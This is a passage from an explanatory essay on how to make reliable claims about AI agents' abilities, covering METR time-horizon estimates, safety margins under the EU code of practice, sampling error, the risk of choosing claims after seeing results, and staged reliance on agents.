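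Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought the threshold had probably been crossed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She may be right, but the intervals alone do not establish it. METR also attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI's contribution would then be a speed-up of about 1.8 times, so whether the threshold has been crossed may depend on whether it refers to the whole acceleration or only to AI's part. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot narrow the interval themselves. If taking precautions early would do much less harm than taking them late, though, Anthropic need not settle whether it has crossed the threshold before taking them.

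Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commit to including a safety margin when they decide whether a model's large-scale risks are acceptable. The margin must account for possible improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that might not have drawn out its full abilities, and safeguards that might fail. More attempts at the same tasks would not reveal most of these errors. Companies choose the width of the margin but must justify it.

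### When the margin leaves too little

One objection to such margins is that they can make claims useless. Knowing that a model can reliably do seven-second tasks helps almost nobody, and a developer who can never rule out a dangerous ability may have to restrict a harmless model. If evaluators allow for sampling error, unfamiliar tasks and weak elicitation all at once, they may be unable to say either "it can" or "it cannot" about nearly everything that people want to know.

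More testing reduces sampling error. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts shrinks the guard band for a claim of 90% from six percentage points to less than two. But testing long tasks takes many hours of human work, because METR needs people to do most of its tasks first to find out how long they take. Having one person do each of 299 different eight-hour tasks would take 2,392 hours. More testing also can't change how gradually a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Even with unlimited data, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be far below its 50% horizon.

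Narrower claims can help more, because length is only one of the things that make tasks hard. The claim that OpenAI's agents can monitor training runs is much closer to being true than the claim that they can do two-hour research tasks. METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded at a third of the tasks around its horizon. A self-model with good discrimination would be valuable because it could help identify such tasks in advance, and the agent would be reliable on them even though it fails half of all tasks of that length.

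However, evaluators must not choose the narrow claim after seeing the results. Suppose an agent has a success probability just below 0.9 at each of 20 kinds of task, and an evaluator tries each kind 29 times. There is about a 60% chance that the agent will have a perfect record on at least one kind. The evaluator would then need fresh attempts at that kind before claiming that the agent can do it.

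Users can also rely on an agent in stages, beginning with work that someone checks or can undo and dropping the checks once the agent's record justifies it. If an agent completes 30 checked tasks a week without a failure, its record would support a claimed success rate of 90% after one week and 99% after ten, provided the tasks remain similar. Its work may be useful in the meantime, since a user who checks every result may accept a success rate of 80%. OpenAI also released Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities in stages, first to a small group of testers and then more widely, though mainly to limit misuse.

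Staged reliance works only if people go back a stage when conditions change. New software around the model can change its success rate as much as it did for Muse Wonder Full, and a new version may fail at tasks the old one could do. The old record shows where to expect the boundary, but the user has to test again to find out whether it has moved.
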